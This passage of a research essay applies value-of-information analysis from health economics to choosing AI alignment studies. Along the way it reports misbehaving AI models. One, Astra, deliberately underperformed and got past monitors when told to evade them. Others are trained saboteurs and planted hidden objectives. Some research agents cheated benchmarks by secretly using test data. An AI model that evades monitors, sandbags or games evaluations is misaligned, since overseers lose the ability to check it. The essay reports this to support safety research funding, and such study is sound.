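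The simulation's estimates of the rates themselves were usually within a factor of two to five of the real figure. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, where the simulation predicted 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools worked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

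They also compared the simulation with the simplest prediction, that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better overall. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that it would be better, so this is a useful negative result.

For VOI, though, accuracy in the cases where the rate changes matters more than overall accuracy, because a forecast that confirms an expected rate rarely changes a decision. The simulation beat the simple prediction in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer can't tell beforehand which categories will change that much.

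The main study excludes business customers, coding agents and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. It also sets a threshold of about 3 per 100,000 for detecting a new misbehaviour. A model's sabotage of its user's work would probably go unnoticed if it happened once in ten million conversations, or if the graders couldn't recognise it. For such behaviour, the chance that a test result transfers is still a guess, so an analyst has to reduce the value of the study.

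### How quickly findings expire

The shoulder and heart-drug analyses used time horizons of 20 and 10 years, but AI models change much faster. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that 17 models had led its capabilities index since GPT-4 lost the lead in February 2024. The median time at the top was about seven weeks, compared with 352 days for GPT-4. At seven weeks each, more than 30 models would take the lead in the 4.5 years it takes to get results from the shoulder trial.

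However, seven weeks is too short a time horizon for most findings, because people keep using a model after it loses the lead, and Epoch AI counts even a small improvement as a change at the top. Findings can also hold for the next model. GPT-5.4 came out 12 weeks after GPT-5.2, and for nine of Williams and colleagues' 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between the two. But a finding can also become out of date without a new model. Rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions.

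Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, may lose its value. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers helped write a mid-2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its Astra model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When told to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and it stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

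The decline could go further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' fear that other companies will copy and extend Astra's design until nobody can read a model's reasoning. If that happened, a comparison of chain-of-thought monitors would lose most of its value, even if its results had been correct, and research on other ways to audit a model would become more valuable.

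A half-life suits this situation better than a fixed horizon. Suppose the question a study addresses has an even chance of becoming irrelevant each year, which gives it a half-life of one year. Ignoring discounting, delaying the results by a year would then halve the study's expected value. With a half-life of 10 years, the same delay would reduce it by about 7 per cent. When the half-life is one year, a small study now can be worth more than a large one next year. Funders could estimate half-lives by repeating old tests on new models and recording which results still hold.

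### Research that creates new options

Even with good inputs, VOI would miss much of what alignment researchers do. The EVPI measures only the gain from choosing better among a fixed list of options. If a developer knew exactly how well every existing auditing tool worked, the EVPI would be zero, even if all of them were poor and a better tool could be worth a great deal.

Many agendas in Arb Research's review aim to develop new methods, so the question of which existing treatment is better doesn't fit them. Researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks hope to predict how a model will act in new situations and to change its goals safely. Others are trying to make models forget dangerous knowledge, or to design systems that settle for a good enough result instead of pursuing a goal to extremes.

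Medicine has the same division. Woods and colleagues note that basic and preclinical science receives an important part of health research funding, but they intend their own method for studies that inform near-term healthcare spending, such as trials, cost studies and surveys of illness. The NHS already has many treatments to compare, however, while a developer worried about a superhuman model that conceals its aims may have no adequate safeguard to test.

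An analyst can still value a new option with an extension of the formula. If a developer will test the new option before using it, then:

Expected value = P(success) × E[max(gain, 0)] − cost

P(success) is the chance that the project produces something usable, and the gain is how much better that result is than the best existing option. The maximum appears because the developer can discard an option that turns out worse.

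A hypothetical project has a 30 per cent chance of producing a new auditing tool, which would be equally likely to find 20 more flaws per 100 than existing tools or 10 fewer. A developer that adopted the tool untested would find 5 more flaws per 100 on average, so the project is worth 1.5 extra flaws per 100 before costs. If the developer tested the tool perfectly and used it only if it helped, the average gain would be 10, and the project's value would double to 3. A harmful tool is a realistic possibility, because one of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools, which steers a model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

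P(success) is the obstacle because there is no good record of how often alignment projects produce something usable. Ordinary VOI is still useful at each stage of a project, when the funder can continue or stop. A short experiment on a prototype has value if a bad result would lead the funder to end the project and free the rest of the money. This assumes the funder could stop, which may be hard when people's jobs depend on the work and few outsiders can judge it.

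Some alignment research agendas already resemble the evaluative research that health economists study. Sheshadri and colleagues compare auditing tools, Williams and colleagues compare ways of predicting misbehaviour, and Wang and colleagues compare ways of making test models. AI control research can also compare safeguards by how much useful work they allow and how much sabotage they prevent. Developers or other researchers could use each of these results to choose between existing options, so VOI applies with little change.

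### Research with harmful side effects

A funder can ignore an unhelpful result, but once it is published, other people may use it in ways the funder wouldn't choose. SWOG's negative estimates similarly came from how doctors would respond to a trial.

Alignment research can speed up AI capabilities because a model that does what people want is more useful and more profitable. Arb Research describes an agenda that deliberately looks for "negative alignment taxes", meaning methods that improve both alignment and capabilities. Alignment research can also make a dangerous system just safe enough for a company to release.

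The second effect could make research harmful. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and research would lower the chance to 1.5 per cent. The public gains from a release only if the chance is below 1 per cent, but the company accepts up to 2 per cent because it wouldn't bear the whole loss. If the company would otherwise have held the system back, the research leads to a release that leaves the public worse off. But if the company would have released it anyway, perhaps because it underestimated the danger or feared a rival, the research makes the public much safer. With these invented figures, the research does more good than harm if there is more than a one in eight chance that the company would have released the system anyway.

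That threshold is fairly easy to meet where competition is strong, but it depends on how far the research lowers the risk and how much risk the company would accept. If the research lowered the chance of disaster only to 1.9 per cent, the chance of a release anyway would have to be above 22.5 per cent. A funder could estimate these quantities roughly and include the harm in the calculation, instead of assuming that all safety research is good or that anything useful to companies is bad.

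The size of the side effect also depends on who else would do the work. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff, mostly paid by industry, already work on adjusting models' outputs to make them behave better. One more grant there would probably do little good or harm. Companies have less reason to pay for theory that might matter only for much more powerful systems, so a grant for that work is more likely to produce research that wouldn't otherwise exist.

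A funder can also limit who sees a result. Sharing a new method only with developers' safety teams or a government institute would reduce the risk of misuse, but fewer people could benefit from the method or check it for mistakes.

Evaluative studies usually reveal less that would help anyone build a more powerful model. From a finding that no tool works well on the hardest test models, for instance, developers mostly learn not to trust their audits. The greater danger is that a study falsely reassures developers. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' study found the hidden behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models. A developer that expected the same success on its own frontier model might release a system that it would have held back without the study.

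## Attempts to put numbers on alignment research

No funder appears to have published an EVSI for an alignment research agenda. Since 2022, though, several groups have estimated some of the inputs it would need, such as how promising different research areas are, how valuable past grants were, and how much new evidence would change people's beliefs about AI risk.

### Ratings of research areas

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security research. Only 53 took part, giving 546 assessments across 105 areas, about five per area.

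Respondents chose the categories they knew best and rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The "importance" statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The "tractability" statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

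This resembles the formula for research that creates new options, with tractability in place of the chance of success, importance in place of the gain, and the $10 million as the cost. But the experts rated their agreement with statements rather than estimating probabilities or amounts of harm. Two experts could both answer 5 even if one thought an area would cut the risk by a tenth and the other thought it would halve it. So although the top area's promise score was 4.6 times the bottom area's, $10 million wouldn't necessarily do 4.6 times as much good there.

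Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a promise score of 21.25. Only three people rated its importance, and all gave it 5. If a fourth had answered "neutral", the area would have dropped to joint fourth. Another 29 areas, including evaluations of how well AI can automate AI research, had too few ratings to rank.

The survey is more informative where more people answered. The table compares three areas with strong agreement and two with strong disagreement. The last column is the average of the variances of the importance and tractability ratings, which would be about 4 if half the respondents had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5.

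| Research area | People rating it | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 | 0.44 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 | 2.80 |
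| Feature and circuit analysis | 6–7 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 | 2.56 |

O'Brien and colleagues treat consensus as a reason to fund an area, which is sensible for choosing what to support now. Disagreements may matter more when a funder is deciding what evidence to pay for. Feature and circuit analysis, in which researchers reverse-engineer small parts of a neural network, got an average importance rating of 3.43 because some experts rated it very highly and others thought little of it. If a funder's choice depends on which group is right, testing whether this work helps catch real flaws could be worth more than another study confirming that monitoring is useful.

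The spread of answers is still a poor substitute for a prior. The survey didn't ask anyone for a range, and two experts who disagree may each be certain or may have read the word "significantly" differently.

The ranking also depends on the size of the budget. Access control, which limits who can use a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and came 44th. A funder with $100 million might rank it much higher. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* similarly found that the most cost-effective priorities were mostly shared resources, assessment protocols and ways of responding to incidents, while the most important tended to need large institutions or deep technical research.

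### Six people value nine grants

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six people who knew the field to estimate what each of nine past grants had achieved compared with the others, counting only what wouldn't have happened without the grant. These were the grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, made in 2018 to reduce AI risk, and the largest was about $1.1 million. The six were judging work that had already happened, whereas experts who rate a whole research area have to imagine what the money would buy. The exercise is close to the review of old grants that a funder would need to work out a success rate.

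The raters began with two methods. In the first, an app showed them pairs of grants, and they estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant in the same category, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. They gave their answers as 90 per cent intervals.

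Five people valued all nine grants by both methods, which gives 45 pairs of intervals, each from one person valuing one grant. In 19 of the pairs, the intervals didn't overlap. One rater's intervals didn't overlap for six of the nine grants, and another's for only one. Intervals that conflict this often are too narrow, as Sempere also concluded. An analyst who used them as priors would usually underestimate the value of further research.

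After an hour's discussion, the raters mostly agreed. Sempere considers this weak evidence of accuracy, since people may converge because of social pressure as well as shared knowledge. Wide intervals can also overlap even when raters disagree. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, all six final intervals overlapped, but one ran from 0.1 to 1,000, on a scale where the nine grants should have added up to about 100. Another ran from −16 to 54, so that rater thought the grant might have done harm.

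Many raters thought one grant accounted for most of the value. Before the discussion, one rater attributed 71 per cent of the total value to the Oxford grant, which cost $429,770. If alignment research is this uneven, a five-point scale like the one O'Brien and colleagues used will hide most of the differences between areas.

The exercise took roughly three to five hours per grant, about as long as SWOG's researchers needed to estimate an EVSI for a cancer trial. But relative values, unlike an EVSI, don't show whether even the best grant was worth its cost.

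### From a grant to the risk of extinction

Sempere therefore tried a second approach, multiplying the probabilities of the steps by which the Oxford group, GovAI, might reduce existential risk. He supposed a 12 per cent chance that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030, a 30 per cent chance that this happens in Britain, and a 90 per cent chance that Google DeepMind is then the developer. In that case, GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 per cent.

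He reported a risk reduction of 0.081 percentage points. The four steps multiply to 0.162, and he seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50 per cent. He then replaced the single numbers with distributions, as a health economist would, and reported 0.52. The averages of those distributions multiply to about 0.052, so the published figure appears to have a misplaced decimal point. The corrected results still differ by a factor of three, mainly because the distribution for GovAI's effect averages 2.6 percentage points instead of 5.

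Sempere prefers this method for important decisions because other people can inspect each step. The two mistakes support his view, since nobody could have found a similar one in an unexplained rating of 71 out of 100.

He priced the result using another writer's estimate that donors should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. This is the closest equivalent to a cost-effectiveness threshold in any of these exercises, but its upper end is ten times its lower end, a far wider range than NICE's.

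Even at the lower price, a reduction of 0.052 percentage points would be worth $520 million, over a thousand times the cost of the Oxford grant, so neither arithmetic error would change the decision to fund it. The estimated effect of GovAI's work matters far more, and Sempere based it mostly on the group's founder having taken a senior post at DeepMind. A funder who thought the work was equally likely to help or to do the same amount of harm would put its expected value at zero.

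### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models that measure the output of training schemes, workshops and prizes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) instead of estimating existential risk. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works at their peak on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist deliberately misleading inputs. The analysts give more or less weight to work by other people, on other topics or at other dates.

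The estimates vary enormously. A $9 million student fellowship produced an estimated 43 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), or 4.7 per million dollars. A $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produced an estimated 150, or 29,000 per million dollars. That is about $35 for a year of a scientist's work, which is hard to believe. The analysts warn against taking the numbers out of context.

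The discount rate matters much more here than in medicine. In the models, research loses 20 per cent of its value with each year of delay, partly because early researchers can influence how a small field grows, so one research year now is worth about six in eight years' time. Research might instead become 20 per cent more valuable each year, because later researchers will have more advanced AI models to study. A research year now would then be worth less than a quarter of one in eight years' time. The choice of discount rate can reverse the ranking of programmes for students and programmes for professionals.

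A QARY measures the effort that goes into research, not its result, so it isn't equivalent to a QALY despite the similar name. A year on an agenda that fails can count as much as a year on one that succeeds. In a VOI calculation, QARYs would help describe a project's size and cost, but the analyst would still need to estimate what the project might find.

Units meant to measure results can be poorly defined. In the discussion of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, one commenter objected that a "5%" improvement in AI policy was "very badly defined" and expected any clarification to change people's estimates drastically.

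### Questions that would move a forecast

One study of AI risk uses the term "value of information". In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). They asked each person which possible events in the coming decades would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They used the responses to write 75 forecasting questions with definite yes or no answers.

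Write U for extinction, c for a "yes" to one of the questions and ¬c for a "no". The value of the question is:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(¬c) × KL(P(U|¬c) ‖ P(U))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A question scores highly if its answer would change the forecast a lot and neither answer is nearly certain in advance. McCaslin and colleagues then divide the question's score by the maximum possible score, which is what the forecaster would gain by learning for certain whether U will happen.

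Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent. There is a 20 per cent chance of a warning sign that would raise the forecast to 30 per cent. Without the warning sign, the forecast must fall to 5 per cent for the average to stay at 10. The question of whether the sign will appear has a VOI of 0.044, which is 13.6 per cent of the maximum of 0.325.

Eight superforecasters scored 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The highest score, 6.34 per cent, went to a question about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response to them. The highest-scoring website question, at 0.28 per cent, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored on average nine times as high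 as those from the websites (P = 0.025).

This comparison is biased towards the interview questions, because the same superforecasters had already given quick scores to all 75, and the researchers used these scores to help choose the shortlist. They chose the website questions mainly for popularity. The result shows that interviews followed by screening can find better questions than choosing by popularity, but not how much of the improvement came from the interviews. The screening was also unreliable, as it eliminated the question that later came first, which the researchers had restored for a supplementary survey.

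The scores also depend heavily on a few respondents. For every question, at least one respondent would have learned little or nothing from the answer, and a single high score can dominate an average of eight responses.

### Why a better forecast may change nothing

The formula that McCaslin and colleagues use includes no options to choose between and no payoffs, so it measures something different from VOI in health economics. In the warning sign example, suppose the disaster would cost $10 billion and a $1 billion precaution would prevent it. At a 10 per cent risk, the precaution is exactly worth its cost. Knowing whether the warning sign appears before deciding would let the decision-maker pay only when the risk is 30 per cent, which saves $400 million on average. If the precaution cost $4 billion, it would be too expensive even at 30 per cent, so the same knowledge would be worth nothing,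 but the question scores 13.6 per cent in both cases.

A question with a low score can also be valuable. If its answer were equally likely to move the forecast to 9.5 or 10.5 per cent, the question would score only 0.04 per cent of the maximum, but with the $1 billion precaution it would still be worth $25 million.

One of the actual questions shows the same problem. The question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut a substantial number of people out of things such as voting, their bank accounts or the internet. Both the superforecasters and a separate group of experts worried about AI risk rated it the most informative of the questions for 2030. On average, a "yes" would raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from 0.25 to 3.4 per cent and the experts' estimate from 17 to 32 per cent.

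Suppose a government would adopt a strict licensing law if the risk were above 5 per cent. If it trusted the superforecasters, it wouldn't adopt the law even if the answer to the most informative question for 2030 were "yes". If it trusted the experts, it would adopt the law now, and a "no" would change that decision only if the experts had thought a "yes" at least 44 per cent likely. If they had thought a "yes" less likely than that, the question would be worth nothing to the government, whichever group it trusted.

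Most of these questions also concern events that a funder can't commission a study to settle. It can only wait until 2030, for example, to see whether AI systems stop people from voting. But the method would also work for research results. Forecasters could estimate the chance that a new auditing tool finds at least eight of ten flaws planted by an outside team, and how each result would change their view of the tool. Their estimates would supply the probabilities for an EVSI calculation, and the funder would have to add its options and what each is worth.

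### Measured results as a source of priors

For some problems, researchers can try many methods and record the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw its scores before trying again.

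Each score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closes. A method that raises a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues combined with a geometric mean, so a method gets zero overall if it leaves even one benchmark unimproved. Closing 50 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 2 per cent on another gives a combined score of 10 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for an ordinary average.

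For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for their results on that benchmark kept their gains when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems after spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest, because the humans had no chance to revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scores. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was.

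These results could supply a prior for another training method aimed at one of the same problems. The scores include failures, which published research usually leaves out. An analyst could fit a model like the one Glynn and colleagues used for past trials, with alignment problems in place of disease areas. The analyst should use scores on unseen tests where possible, and shouldn't treat the 150 methods as independent results, because the agents shared a leaderboard and built on each other's code, so many later methods were variations on earlier ones.

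There is much less evidence on human proposals. For four of the seven problems, at least one human idea improved every benchmark without significantly damaging the model's general abilities. No human idea did so for the other three. At least four of the 30 ideas therefore met this demanding standard on the first try. A funder could use that as a pessimistic starting point for an untested proposal, since most grants would give researchers time to revise a method that failed.

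None of this gives a prior for a whole agenda such as scalable oversight. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks because success on them is easy to measure. They contrast these with tasks where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors go unnoticed. Even with benchmarks, monitors caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. In some of them, the agent had secretly used benchmark data or resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

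The study also shows how a cheap experiment can inform a spending decision. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results. Eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200 at $150 an hour, so a laboratory working on similar problems has reason to spend that money on something other than human ideas.

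An agent costs about $4 an hour in model charges. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, plus the computing needed to train and test the models. An hour's discussion among Sempere's six raters would cost $900 at the researchers' rate. When a trial is this cheap, a funder should usually run it without calculating its value first. The calculation is more useful for studies that need access to frontier models or months of skilled work.

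## A worked calculation for one alignment study

An AI company audits each new model for hidden objectives, which are goals that the model pursues but doesn't admit to when asked. The company could replace its auditing method with a new, more expensive one. A study could compare the two methods on test models with planted objectives. Before paying for the study, the company wants to know what the result would be worth.

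All the figures for this decision are invented. The new method's gain in detection has a normal prior with a mean of 2 percentage points and a standard deviation of 15. The company requires a gain of at least 5 points to justify the extra cost, including time spent on false alarms. With a 5-point gain, the new method would find the hidden objective in five more of every 100 models that have one. The expected gain is 3 points below the threshold, so the company should keep the old method for now, with a 42 per cent chance that this is the wrong choice.

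### How the inputs compare with published results

The calculation assumes that both methods detect about half of the hidden objectives, which is realistic. In 2025, the red-teaming agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a contest from the same year in which three of four human teams found a planted objective. In their own 2026 tests, an AI agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with the best tool.

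Some published results come from very few models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The sabotaging models were not trained to hide what they did. A method that catches only 37 per cent of such models would still catch all three about one time in 20.

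The best comparison for the prior is the set of 12 tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. Compared with ordinary chat, the results ranged from a gain of 22.5 points to a loss of 13.2. Their published averages give a mean gain of about 4 points and a standard deviation of roughly 10, so the invented prior has a slightly lower mean and a considerably larger standard deviation. No tool would have met the 5-point requirement on the hardest group of test models.

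The measured gain from a more recent tool depends heavily on which baseline it is compared with. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With it, the agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs on Sheshadri and colleagues' models. That is 6 points above the 53 per cent that Shenoy and colleagues report for the next-best tool, a gain that would just justify the switch, but only 1 point above the 58.0 per cent that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best tool.

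### What the study is worth

The formula for the shoulder trial also works here. The expected shortfall is 3 points and the standard deviation is 15, so:

EVPI = 15 × φ(0.2) − 3 × Φ(−0.2) = 15 × 0.391 − 3 × 0.421 = 4.6

Perfect information would therefore be worth 4.6 points per audit, nearly as much as a free 5-point improvement in detection. With the published tools' mean of 4 and standard deviation of 10, it would be worth 3.5 points.

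A real study measures the gain with some error. If each method detects about half of the objectives and the company runs n audits with each, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

This comes to 10 points for 50 audits per method and 22.4 points for 10. The next step is to find how far the study is likely to move the company's estimate, using the formula for s_n from the shoulder trial. For 50 audits per method:

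s_n = 15² / √(15² + 10²) = 12.5

Putting 12.5 in place of 15 in the EVPI formula gives an EVSI of 3.6.

| Audits per method | Standard error | s_n | Gain the study must show before the company switches | EVSI per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.4 | 8.4 | 11.7 points | 2.0 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 points | 3.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 15.0 | 5.0 points | 4.6 |

The smaller study has one-fifth as many audits as the larger one but more than half its value. The company gives the smaller study's result 31 per cent of the weight and leaves the rest on the prior, compared with 69 per cent for the larger study's result. The smaller study must therefore show a larger gain before the company switches.

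These figures are calculated as if every audit were independent, but audits of the same planted behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one group of models to oppose AI regulation, and the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and 15 of 16 with the best tools. If 50 audits covered only 14 behaviours and gave no more information than 14 independent audits, the study would be worth 2.4 points instead of 3.6. Testing both methods on the same models would recover some of this lost value, because differences between models would partly cancel out.

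The study should also measure the results of whole audits, because a company that tested only the tool's output would overestimate the gain. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. The agent never asked a model to continue plain text in two-thirds of the runs where it could. An agent given summaries of a model's increasingly enthusiastic behaviour mistook the enthusiasm for sycophancy.

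### Adding the chance of transfer

The calculation so far assumes that a gain on test models is also a gain on real ones. Suppose instead that the chance of this is 50 per cent. If the results transfer, the gain is the same on real models. If they don't, the new method is no better than the old one but still costs more. The study uses only test models, so it provides no evidence about whether the results transfer.

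Every gain in the study now counts for half. To expect 5 points on real models, the company needs an estimate of 10 points on test models, and the study would have to show a gain of 13.6. With p for the chance of transfer and μ for the estimated gain on test models after the study, the value is:

EVSI = p × E[max(μ − 5/p, 0)]

Before the study, μ has a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 12.5. At 50 per cent, the company needs μ to exceed 10. The average amount by which it does so, counting lower values as zero, is 1.97 points, and half of that gives the study a value of about 1.0 point. At 20 per cent, the company needs μ to exceed 25, which requires a measured gain of 35 points. The chance of that is only 3 per cent, and the same calculation gives the study a value of about 0.03 points.

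Information about transfer alone is worth nothing to the company, because it would keep the old method either way. Even if it learned for certain that the results transfer, it would expect a gain of only 2 points, which is too little to justify switching.

Suppose the study measures the gain and settles whether it transfers. Half of the time the gain transfers, and the study is worth the full 3.6 points. The other half of the time the company keeps the old method and loses nothing. The study is therefore worth 1.8 points on average, although its two parts are worth 1.0 and zero separately.

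| Chance of transfer | Study of the gain | Study of transfer | Study of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.72 |

The company switches only if the gain is large and it transfers. When transfer is in doubt, evidence of a large gain often isn't enough to make it switch, and evidence of transfer is useless unless the company also has reason to expect a large gain. A funder that scores the two proposals separately would reject the study of transfer at any price. At 20 per cent, it would probably reject the study of the gain too, although the two studies together are worth more than 20 times as much as the study of the gain alone.

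The size of this effect depends on treating transfer as all or nothing. If the company knew that real models would show exactly half the gain, the study would still be worth 1.0, but there would be nothing more to learn about transfer. The truth is probably in between. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours that they had trained into models after building their add-on. The models described these behaviours in 22 and 26 per cent of responses. The rates fell to 8 and 10 per cent when the behaviour was already in the original model, as an accidental flaw in a company's own model would be.

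### Two agendas without an exchange rate

The audit calculation doesn't need a common unit because the company is choosing between two ways of doing the same job. Suppose a funder could instead spend the same money on a study of ways to train models not to deceive users. It expects the audit study to lead to finding one more hidden objective, and the training study to prevent 3,000 deceptive answers (both figures are invented). The audit study is the better choice if finding one hidden objective is worth more than preventing 3,000 deceptive answers.

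Health funders meet the same problem when they compare trials by their primary outcomes. Glynn and colleagues compare the shoulder trial, at £21 per point, with a hypothetical proposal that costs £40,000 per death avoided. The two are equally good value if avoiding a death is worth about 1,900 points on the shoulder index, or about 9 QALYs by their conversion. An analyst can estimate whether preventing a death in the relevant patients would save more than 9 QALYs. The answer will usually be clear for young accident victims, but less clear for very frail people.

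Nobody has done the equivalent work for hidden objectives and deceptive answers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* warns that evaluations such as Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment. The paper also doesn't test whether its improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

A funder who thinks one hidden objective could lead to a catastrophe might value finding it as highly as preventing a million deceptive answers. Another might think most hidden objectives are harmless quirks and put the figure at 100. The two funders would rank the studies in opposite orders even if they agreed on every detection rate and probability in both calculations, so larger samples or better models wouldn't settle the disagreement.

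The funder can still calculate the exchange rate at which the ranking changes. If everyone on its panel puts the rate well above 3,000, or everyone puts it well below, the panel can rank the two studies without agreeing on an exact number. If their figures fall on both sides, the panel at least knows that the exchange rate is what it disagrees about.

### What a funder could still use

The easiest part of value of information analysis is naming the decision that a study would change. Applicants could say who would act on the result and what result would make them act. In the audit example, they might write that the company will adopt the new method if it finds at least 14 percentage points more of the planted objectives. A funder can ask the company whether it would switch at 14 points or wait for more evidence.

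For some proposals, no plausible result would change the decision. Glynn analysed a proposed trial of a cancer drug that cost £6,042 a month, comparing treatment until the cancer progressed with stopping after six or 12 months. Stopping at six months saved so much money that it would have been the better choice even if it cut the time before progression by 203 months, and the average time before progression on continuous treatment was about 36 months. Glynn therefore put the value of the trial at zero, though he noted doctors might not change their practice without it.

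Claxton's first hurdle is to compare a study's cost with the EVPI, which can be done without a sample size. Suppose the new auditing method costs an extra £10,000 per audit. Since the company would pay this for a 5-point gain, each point is worth £2,000 per audit. If it expects to run 50 audits while the result is still relevant, each point of EVPI is worth £100,000. With a 50 per cent chance of transfer, perfect information about both the gain and whether it transfers would be worth 2.3 points, or £230,000, so any study that costs more fails this test.

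If comparing the methods on 50 audits each would cost £120,000, the study passes easily. But without evidence about transfer, its result is worth only about £98,000, which is less than the study would cost, so the study should not go ahead in that form.

When the inputs are this uncertain, a range is less misleading than a single figure. Glynn and colleagues suggest using alternative values when no single estimate of a treatment's effect is adequate. The value of £98,000 assumes that the prior has a standard deviation of 15 points. At 10 points it would be £23,000, and at 20 it would be £192,000. Varying the chance of transfer from 20 to 80 per cent would move the value from £3,000 to £251,000. The study's cost falls within both ranges, so the funder can't tell whether to pay for the study, but it does know which two inputs to investigate.

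### Valuing a pilot by the study that follows

A pilot or feasibility study often changes no treatment decision by itself. Glynn values it by the later study it makes possible. His example is a proposal to test psychological therapy, alone or with antipsychotic drugs, for children and young people with a first episode of psychosis. The applicants asked for £601,481 for a two-year study of 90 patients to find out whether a full trial was possible.

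There was no direct evidence comparing the treatments, so Glynn used the record of past trials to construct a prior in which the odds ratio for relapse ranged from 0.19 to 4.39. In expectation, this uncertainty would cause 181 avoidable relapses a year, or 2,114 over 15 years after discounting.

The full trial's results wouldn't be available for about eight years, two for the feasibility study and about six for the trial. By then, only 850 of those relapses would still be avoidable. Past feasibility studies had led to a full trial 64 per cent of the time, which reduces the expected number to 544. This is still an upper limit, because it is based on the EVPI.

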